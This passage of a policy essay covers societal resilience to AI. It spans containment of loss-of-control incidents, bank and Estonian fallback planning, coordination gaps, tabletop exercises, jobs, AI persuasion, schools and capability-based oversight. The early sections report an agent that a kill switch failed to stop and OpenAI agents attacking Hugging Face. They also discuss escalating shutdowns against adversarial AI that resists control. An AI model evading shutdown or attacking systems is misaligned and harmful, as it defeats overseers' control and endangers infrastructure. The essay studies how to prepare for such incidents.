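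Developers can act fastest, so American agencies have started with them. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Under these practices, developers should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should expect agents to frequently find gaps in their controls. They should also hold drills, and start or resume work only when their leadership is satisfied, which leaves the company that had the incident to judge when it is over.

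A legal requirement for a "kill switch" on advanced AI is still a proposal. It has some support in both American parties, but experts doubt anyone could turn off every AI system, according to an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). Even a switch for one system can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a kill switch did not stop an agent.

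### Classes of containment

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University sets out what governments might do if a developer's own controls fail. He considers only catastrophic incidents and divides them into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan helps only with the first kind. For the second, he recommends preparing beforehand so that regaining control becomes costly rather than impossible, for instance by making sure that people can physically shut down power stations whatever happens to the computers. Such preparation might not be enough against a system far more capable than its overseers.

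He also distinguishes accidents, in which no AI system is trying to escape control, from adversarial cases. For example, trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of cash before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit breakers* for accidents, which are automatic interruptions that engineers install in advance and can easily reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading after steep falls, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range.

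An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so an interruption that resets quickly could be useless. Gruetzemacher recommends *escalation* instead. Officials authorise each stronger measure deliberately, at a higher level of government each time, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes:

| Class | How much it interrupts | Circuit breakers, for accidents | Escalation, for adversaries |
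|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, limits on speed, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Parts of critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of the national network | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, help from other countries |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

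A Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control altogether. He generally advises against automatic triggers at this level, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

Stopping the system also does not end the emergency. Officials have to remove the threat before they reconnect everything, or the emergency will start again. The shutdown does more damage each day that the removal takes.

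The framework contains little guidance on how to recognise an incident, which may be the hardest part. Before choosing a response, officials would have to work out whether an incident was an accident or an attack by an adversary, which can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Gruetzemacher lists this omission among his paper's limitations, along with the lack of a plan for international cooperation.

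### Harm from the response

Societies therefore have to withstand the response as well as the incident. Suppose that closing a region's data centres for a day costs $1 billion and, if a warning is genuine, prevents $5 billion of damage. On average, closing them is worthwhile only if the warning is more than 20% likely to be genuine. If hospitals, shops and banks have prepared to work offline, and this reduces the cost of the closure to $250 million, the threshold falls to 5%.

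Gruetzemacher also argues, without giving numbers, that leaders will order a shutdown in time only if they believe the country can bear it. His priorities are food, medicines and spare power supplies. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also expects preparation to deter AI systems from trying to take control, because success would be less certain. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether such a system would weigh its chances this way.

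His rule for when to act is less convincing. He suggests ordering a class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. But a shutdown can't undo past damage, so the decision should depend on how much damage the shutdown can still prevent. In the example, officials who waited for the first $1 billion of losses would have given up part of the shutdown's benefit.

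He also wants each circuit breaker to disconnect the AI if the breaker itself fails. That is safe for a trading system, but for a hospital or power grid that depends on AI, it is safe only if something else can take over.

### How banks plan for outages

Banks check this using a method called *operational resilience*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority require financial firms to identify their *important business services*, such as making payments. For each service, the firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it considers tolerable, usually expressed as a length of time. The firm then lists the people, software and suppliers the service needs, and shows that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025.

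*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that rules for trustworthy AI do not contain incidents or keep essential services running. If a bank's payments depend on a model and the supplier goes offline, the payments will stop, even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented. Often one department checks whether the model is fair while another plans for outages, so nobody may ask what happens if the model becomes unavailable. Users of Anthropic's blocked models found in June 2026 that this can happen.

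AI can also fail without going offline. Shelby gives the example of a firm that starts lending to a new kind of customer. Its credit model still answers every application on time, and every monitor shows that it is available, but its decisions get steadily worse. This failure would not count against a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime.

### The five steps, and a fallback that is two hours late

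Shelby's AI Resilience Framework has five steps. Suppose a payments firm uses an outside supplier's AI model to check payments for fraud before releasing them, and tolerates an outage of at most 4 hours.

1. **Map the dependencies.** The firm lists every AI component behind each important service, including any hidden inside products it buys. It finds that the payment service can't release anything without the fraud model.
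2. **Classify them.** The firm rates how critical each component is and how easily it could manage without it. A *substitutable* component has a ready replacement, a *degradable* one has a slower or non-AI alternative that works within the tolerance, and an *irreducible* one has neither. The firm rates the fraud model as critical but degradable, because staff used to check payments by hand.
3. **Set a tolerance for wrong answers.** The firm regularly mixes known frauds into the payments. If the model misses more than 2% of them, the firm treats it as having failed, even though it is still running.
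4. **Test the fallback.** The firm switches the model off in a drill. Staff need 6 hours to regain access to old systems, find the procedures and begin releasing payments, so the fallback misses the tolerance by 2 hours.
5. **Add up the exposure to each supplier.** The firm discovers that the search tool its staff use to find those procedures runs on the same supplier's model. A real outage would take longer than the drill.

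The drill changes the classification. A fallback that takes 6 hours does not work within a 4-hour tolerance, so the model is irreducible and belongs in Shelby's highest-risk tier. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if a firm has let the manual process decay while its records still count on it. The firm could repair the fallback in several ways:

| Arrangement | Time until payments resume | Compared with the 4-hour tolerance |
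|---|---|---|
| Staff take over, as in the drill | 6 hours | 2 hours too late |
| The same, but nobody notices the failure for an hour | 7 hours | 3 hours too late |
| Staff practise monthly and keep their access | 3 hours | 1 hour to spare |
| The firm maintains its old rule-based software | 1 hour | 3 hours to spare |
| The firm has already connected a second AI supplier | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours to spare |

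The drill does not justify raising the tolerance to 6 hours, because the tolerance is supposed to reflect how long customers can manage without their money, and the drill did not change that. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If 500 payments an hour need checking and 20 employees can each check 10 an hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour and reaches 3,000 after ten hours.

No firm can do all of this alone. A firm that uses an outside supplier's model may not be able to tell when the supplier has changed it, and a bank can't see how many competitors depend on the same supplier. Under a 2023 law, the British Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, which brings them under the regulators' rules. In July 2026, Shelby said major AI and cloud companies were still expected to be designated.

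In May 2026 the British authorities also warned about AI-enabled attacks. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said jointly that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber operations, and worked faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, to fix weaknesses faster, to consider insurance, and to be able to recover quickly from disruption. The statement introduces no new expectations. It concentrates on attacks that use AI and contains no specific guidance on what a bank should do if its own AI supplier fails, so firms still have to apply the general rules in that case.

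### Estonia's minimum set of state functions

Raieste and colleagues, the Estonian experts whose white paper was discussed under cyber defence, apply the same thinking to a whole country. They want the law to specify a *Minimum Viable State*, the functions that a country cannot lose even for an hour. A function qualifies only if losing it would quickly threaten something such as life, public order or the financial system, and if no reduced version of it would be acceptable. Their examples include the population register, control of the power grid and water supply, emergency phone lines and core payment systems, which can tolerate only minutes of disruption. Taxes, ports and most services of large banks can run in reduced form for hours or days.

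Under this proposal, governments would limit the list of essential services, because a state that tries to protect everything equally will protect nothing well. For each service, the state would record what it depends on and what would replace a lost supplier. It would then rehearse each replacement on a public schedule, because an untested fallback can't be relied on. A regulator could suspend an unsafe system or force its operator to switch to the fallback, much as aviation authorities ground aircraft, and courts could review the order. The state would also give officials the power to act against attacks inside the country, and would do so before they need it.

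Estonia's experience is some evidence that this works. In 2017 the government suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove their identity online. The white paper is not law, and the ministry that helped write it calls it "a contribution to that debate".

24hod.sk's *Aj keby Rusko obsadilo celú krajinu, digitálny štát má fungovať ďalej* (November 2026), a Slovak report based on Politico's, describes Estonia's plan to run its essential digital services from abroad if Russia occupies the country or destroys its data centres. Estonia already keeps copies of important records in Luxembourg. The new plan uses Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as the state's own. Raieste and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier can withdraw a service when a state most needs it, so the state's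 own cloud will have to be able to run the most important functions alone.

Containment would be hard because a Class 1 or Class 2 response might switch off power, water control and telecommunications, which Estonia lists among the functions that can tolerate only minutes of disruption. A government that adopted both plans would have to prepare to deliberately exceed its own limits on disruption. Digital fallbacks would then be little help, and people would depend on generators, paper records, cash and stored food.

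### The coordination gap

Good incident plans can fail when combined if the organizations that wrote them have never compared them. For example, a developer might expect the cloud provider to cut off a dangerous agent, while the cloud provider expects the developer to identify the right account first. The agent would then keep running while each company waited for the other.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies leave this kind of gap. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say which test results would require stronger safeguards or stop a release, but they do not tell cloud providers, power companies or governments what the developer would do if those measures failed, or what it would need from them. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in shared preparation because others would receive much of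 the benefit. The October practices from NIST and its partners partly fill the gap, but they are voluntary and mainly cover how an organisation should handle its own agents.

AI governance could borrow practices from other fields. In the United States, each type of critical infrastructure has a designated federal agency that brings owners and operators together before a crisis. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health emergencies to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. Nuclear regulators use a scale to rate the severity of incidents.

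Mengesha combines these ideas in a *Scenario Response Registry*. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, a cloud provider might promise to suspend an account within 15 minutes of a developer's request, and the authority would notice if the developer had nobody on duty at night to make that request. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

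Companies might still file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, or narrow the scenarios to ones they can handle. A complete set of plans would also show an attacker where the defences are weakest, so Mengesha would restrict access to the filings. He proposes starting with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. He admits that nobody could guarantee compliance, but the registry would have some value even without enforcement, since the developer and cloud provider in the example could discover the problem just by reading each other's plans.

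### What the drills have found

Governments and researchers have mostly held tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The US government held its first in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists spent four hours practising how to share information about an attack on an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. In a second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together, as described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

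Later exercises involved harder decisions. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in which players acted as US government departments and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. The American research organisation RAND ran 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026, and its *Infinite Potential* series collects the plans and capabilities that the players thought they would need.

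Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series supports Mengesha's argument about coordination. Its seven two-hour games simulated a crisis in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without a clear channel to federal agencies. Because these are players' opinions about an invented scenario, they are better evidence of gaps in planning than of how likely such a crisis is.

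The US Army's exercise in April 2026 also suggested a need for better organisation more than for new technology. The Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss AI-driven attacks that move faster than human defenders. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, and that none of them was a product to buy.

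AI companies hold their own exercises. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. According to the Axios report in Ya Libnan, company planners think a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water is the most likely large event, but they focus their planning on educating the members of Congress who would write laws afterwards. Educating legislators does little to keep those services running.

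Tabletop exercises can reveal that two agencies both think they are in charge, but not that a pump's manual valve has rusted shut or that the only employee who knew how to use it has retired. The payments firm learned about its missing two hours only by switching the model off.

### What spare capacity costs

Manual skills can help restore services after a cyberattack. In December 2015, hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and most customers had electricity again within hours. A more automated grid with fewer engineers might have taken longer to recover.

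Those skills are expensive to keep, and companies adopt AI partly to avoid paying for them. Suppose the payments firm loses $1 million for every hour beyond its tolerance, and in a long outage its fallback would start two hours too late, costing it $2 million. Training 30 employees for one day a month, at $300 a day each, costs $108,000 a year, which is worthwhile if such outages happen at least once every 18 years. A second AI supplier at $400,000 a year is worthwhile only if they happen at least once every five years. If the firm expects one every 30 years, neither is worth buying on these figures, though its customers might prefer that it bought one.

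A second supplier can also give less protection than it seems to. Both suppliers may rent machines from the same cloud provider, and the extra connection gives attackers another way in. A firm that wants to switch easily has to avoid features that only one supplier offers, even if they are the best ones. These drawbacks are a good reason to give minor AI tools only light treatment, as Shelby does, and to cap the list of functions that get the most protection, as Raieste and colleagues do.

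For the functions that remain, the cheapest approach may be to use the fallback all the time on a small scale. The payments firm could send 5% of its checks to staff every day, which would keep their access and skills current and let the firm measure the model's accuracy. For digital identity, Raieste and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the alternatives in routine use. This works best while some employees still remember the job. A firm that automates a task before anyone has learned to do it by hand would have to pay to develop that skill from scratch.

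## How work, schools and public information adapt

Changes such as a decline in entry-level jobs or teenagers confiding in chatbots come gradually, from millions of separate decisions by employers, schools and users, most of them reasonable on their own. Nobody can rehearse for them the way a bank can switch off its fraud model and time how long its staff take to replace it. There is no attacker to catch and no moment when an incident begins. The harm is often visible only in statistics, and people can argue for years about whether AI caused it.

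Adapting to such changes still means reducing the harm without changing AI itself, but with benefits, lessons and labels instead of patches and backups. Governments will often have to choose measures before they know what is causing the harm, which favours those that would help whatever the cause.

### First jobs

People fear that AI will take over tasks faster than workers can move to other jobs, starting with the tasks beginners do. Junior employees often do routine work that follows written rules and is easy to check, which suits AI. Doing that work is also how they become senior employees.

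The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

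The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the group of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group. The difference halves to 9 points when the economists adjust for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, and falls to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education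 teaches. Education could therefore be a rival explanation or the route by which AI affects employment. The economists add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Other economists attribute young graduates' difficulty finding work to causes other than AI. David Deming of Harvard University, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects remote work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google pointed to interest rates. According to the Economic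 Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so AI is probably not the main cause.

The payroll data partly address this. Adjusting for remote work alone reduces the 18-point difference only to 15 points, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's argument is a good reason to think hiring is weak generally, but AI could still make it weaker in some occupations. On present evidence, AI probably explains part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

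### Retraining and income support

In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supports training in AI skills, regional centres that connect employers with colleges and unions, and help for small businesses that want to adopt AI. It also wants to work with governments on more ambitious ideas, including benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, public wealth funds, and safety nets that adapt to conditions. The OpenAI Foundation announced a separate programme, Jobs and Economic Futures, in late May 2026. Zaremba says it is separate because of the scale of the economic transition, and describes its aim as understanding and shaping what work and prosperity will mean to future generations, which is too general to test.

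Retraining has a mixed record. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for jobs in particular industries. Participants' earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes select their applicants carefully and work closely with employers. Fortson and colleagues (2017) studied the main federal training programme of the time, which was much less selective, and found that offering people training did not clearly raise their earnings within two and a half years. Training seems to work when a particular employer needs the skill, but such training is hard to arrange if nobody knows which tasks AI will take over next.

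Income support prevents hardship more reliably than it helps people get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, in a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund. Recipients spent more on basics such as food and rent, worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and did not end up in better jobs. The trial took place in an ordinary labour market, so it can't show what people would do if many jobs disappeared at once.

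Retraining programmes and unemployment insurance do not fit the harm in the payroll data very well, because they are mainly for people who lose jobs. American unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, so a graduate whom nobody has hired usually gets nothing. Subsidies for apprenticeships and first jobs would match the problem more closely, and they could help whether the cause is AI, remote work or interest rates. But some employers would take the money for beginners they would have hired anyway.

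Older workers may need different help. Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated that about 6.1 million American workers are in highly exposed jobs and poorly placed to find new ones, for instance because they have little saved or their skills do not transfer. Many do clerical work. No gap has appeared among them yet, so a government could prepare support before they need it.

### How persuasive AI is

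The fear for public debate is that AI will let campaigns, governments and fraudsters cheaply change the minds of huge numbers of people, and that fake images and video will leave people unsure what to believe.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 participants in total. Many of the researchers were at UK AISI or the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

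The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They later trained against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
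| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after training against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the trained debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether participants felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

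In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to professional fundraisers. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore matter little in an autumn election, but one in the last week before the vote might make a difference. Consulting a chatbot every day could also keep renewing the effect.

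These experiments measured AI's effect on paid participants who agreed to a long conversation, so they do not show that AI is deciding elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with the public, but few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to an unknown campaign.

### Labels, detectors and media literacy

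OpenAI supports requiring AI tools to mark the audio and images they generate with their origin, for example by using the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under this standard, a camera or AI tool attaches a record to each file of what made it and how people have edited it since. A cryptographic signature lets software detect changes to the record. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, some platforms remove it, and someone running an open-weight model can choose not to add one, so a missing record doesn't show whether AI made the file. The standard is more useful for showing that something is real, as when a newspaper wants to prove that a photograph came from a camera.

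Visible labels can make people trust accurate news less. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered trust in a headline even if it was true or a human had written it. In conversation, labels may have too little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. People may well want to know where a claim came from, but they can't tell from a label whether to believe it.

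Detecting fakes is no easier. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found that people told fakes from genuine material about 56% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Software does well on the fakes it was trained on, but Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of open-source detectors fell by almost half on fakes that had circulated online in 2024.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if most images are real. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine images, so about 85% of its warnings will be wrong. Such a tool can help a journalist who already suspects an image is fake, but a platform that used it to delete posts automatically would mostly remove genuine ones.

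Media literacy has better evidence, though it comes from the older problem of false news. Guess and colleagues (2020) found that a short set of tips improved Americans' ability to distinguish mainstream from false headlines by about 27%, and some of the benefit lasted for weeks. The tips also helped a highly educated group in India, but not people in a mostly rural part of the country. Readers can examine a headline at leisure, so the tips would help much less against an AI model that makes 37 checkable claims in one conversation, the average in the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models. This limits what adaptation can achieve here, since training a model to be accurate is a change to the model rather than an adaptation by society.

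### Companions and classrooms

Parents worry that chatbots will replace friends, give dangerous advice to a teenager in distress, or do homework that students were supposed to learn from. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, meaning a chatbot they talk to as they would to a friend.

Much less is known about the effects. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 adults for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, 2025). Those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people less lonely in the short term. Neither study shows how growing up with one affects people, because both tested adults for weeks at most.

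The evidence on learning is better, and it shows that a tool's design can matter more than whether students use AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. They did not notice that they had learned less. Other students used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, rather than answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. Nobody knows how several years of use would affect a child's ability to write or concentrate.

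This explains why the OpenAI Foundation starts with independent research. Families and schools already have to decide when children should use AI, and Zaremba wants evidence on where it supports development, what risks it introduces and how both depend on the setting. The results would guide product standards and schools' choices. A rule written before that evidence exists could easily ban a helpful tutor or permit a harmful chatbot. But research is slow, because a study that follows children from 13 to 18 takes five years, and the product it examines will probably be gone by then. The research's independence also needs protection, because the Foundation controls OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the results. Researchers would need access to usage data and the freedom to publish whatever they find.

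In the meantime, OpenAI supports laws requiring companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to minors regularly, offer parental controls, follow set procedures in a crisis, and submit to independent audits. It also supports restricting advertising targeted at minors. For schools, it recommends wider access to AI tools, teacher training, and letting educators decide how fast to adopt AI. Teacher training helps schools adapt to AI, whereas the protections for minors are safeguards that companies build into their products. Wider access will bring AI tools into schools before the Foundation's research can show which ones help.

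Schools could also teach children to cope with change. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, cite an analysis of 38 school programmes with more than 15,000 students, which found gains in coping skills and control of emotions. The programmes were not about AI, and Liu and colleagues call for trials that are. They think such training should supplement fair labour practices and social protection, not replace them.

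### Adapting through use

OpenAI has long argued that people adapt to AI by using it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing successively more powerful systems so that people and institutions could see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adjust the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were still low. *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly says that releasing models in steps gives society time to adapt. The 2026 policy agenda fits this view because it favours free access to ChatGPT and help for workers and businesses that want to adopt AI.

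A teacher who has used a chatbot knows more about its mistakes than one who has only read about it, and unexpected behavior from a weak model does less damage than the same behavior from a strong one. But people learn from using AI only when they can see the result. The Turkish students used AI every session without noticing that it hurt their learning, and the participants in the persuasion experiments could not tell which claims were false. Economists needed the payroll records of millions of people to find a 19% gap in employment, which no job applicant could have seen.

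Many experts consulted by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center think individuals can't adapt to AI alone. The center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* summarises their essays as a call to put institutions first. Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that people cannot realistically find bias and error in complex systems on their own, and need courts, regulators and ombudspersons to do it. Fernando Barrio, a law professor, expects resilience that depends on individuals to be fragile and very unequal.

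The canvass collects informed opinions and does not measure what experts in general believe. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* describes it as non-scientific. The organisers chose and invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least part of it. People with strong views were probably more likely to write an essay. The published multiple-choice questions did not ask whether institutions or individuals should take the lead, so that conclusion is the organisers' reading of the essays. One question did ask how resilient most people would be in adjusting to AI; 53% expected them to be somewhat or very resilient, and 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all.

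Despite this contrast, OpenAI and the respondents both expect institutions to use the time that gradual release gives them. In practice, they disagree about what happens if institutions don't keep up. New releases don't automatically pause while a school system is still evaluating the last model.

### Keeping the ability to refuse

One contributor to Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* warns of resilience that "looks like stability but is actually surrender". Another distinguishes coping with new conditions from being able to contest and change them. This distinction is useful for judging any proposal for adaptation. A measure amounts to resignation if it only helps people put up with a use of AI. It should also preserve their ability to refuse that use or reverse it later.

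People may be unable to refuse AI entirely. David Vivancos, a technology executive who answered the canvass, points out that even a hermit benefits from weather forecasts made with AI, and argues that people who hesitate lose their chance to shape how society uses it. But people can still refuse particular uses without leaving society. A patient can ask for a doctor's opinion, and a rejected borrower can appeal to a bank employee, provided the hospital and bank still employ someone with the skill and authority to decide.

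Unconditional income gives people more choice because it lets them turn down a bad job. Recipients in the American cash trial worked fewer hours, which looks like a drawback if the aim is employment but partly like a success if the aim is choice. Training workers to use AI does less to increase their choice if employers make its use compulsory. Labels showing the origin of news let readers avoid AI-generated news only as long as other news is available.

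Schools can return to an earlier way of teaching if they keep the materials and skills it requires. Sweden's government began paying for more printed textbooks in 2023, after years of schools moving towards screens. It could do this because publishers still made the books and teachers still knew how to use them. A school that adopts an AI tutor can keep the same option by having teachers still teach part of each subject.

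The loss of first jobs may be the hardest change to reverse. If firms hire few beginners for ten years and then need more experienced staff, no subsidy can quickly produce people with ten years' experience. A government that waits for economists to agree on the cause of the hiring gap could therefore lose the chance to close it cheaply. This is a good argument for modest support for apprenticeships now, even if AI explains only a small part of the gap.

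## Public oversight commensurate with capabilities

Backups, apprenticeships and cleaner air place no restrictions on AI developers. The November 2025 essay in which OpenAI proposed the resilience ecosystem also called for public oversight "commensurate with capabilities". This means that developers would have to do or prove more as their models become more capable. Such a rule might impose no duties on a company that makes a homework tutor, require independent tests of a model that finds serious software flaws, and allow a government to stop a model that could shut down a power grid unaided. Few people object to the principle, partly because it leaves almost every difficult choice undecided.

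### What the phrase leaves open

Legislators have to choose how to measure capability. The simplest measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because training methods improve and a model can be trained on another's outputs with relatively little compute. Thresholds also differ between laws. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall just short of California's threshold of 10^26, but would use nine times the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue indicates which companies can afford the duties, but it doesn't measure what their models can do.

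Test results come closest to measuring capability itself. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the results depend on the tester's skill and on whether the model's safeguards are switched on.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed *perplexity*, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A developer gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5,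 as if the models were guessing among that many equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but says he does not know what they would be.

A legal limit on perplexity would be difficult to enforce. Laboratories test on different texts, so their figures are not comparable. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders therefore can't verify its numbers. Later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, can also make the model far more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier, so a developer could stop at the limit and keep improving its model.

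Policymakers also have to specify whether a rule applies before a model's release. OpenAI had not released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so a duty that begins at release would have come too late.

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from saying that it has. A government agency may lack the staff, and a private evaluator may depend on the developer for its fees. The consequences of crossing the threshold can range from publishing a document to halting training, so two rules that are both "commensurate with capabilities" can differ greatly in what they require.

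### OpenAI's two cases

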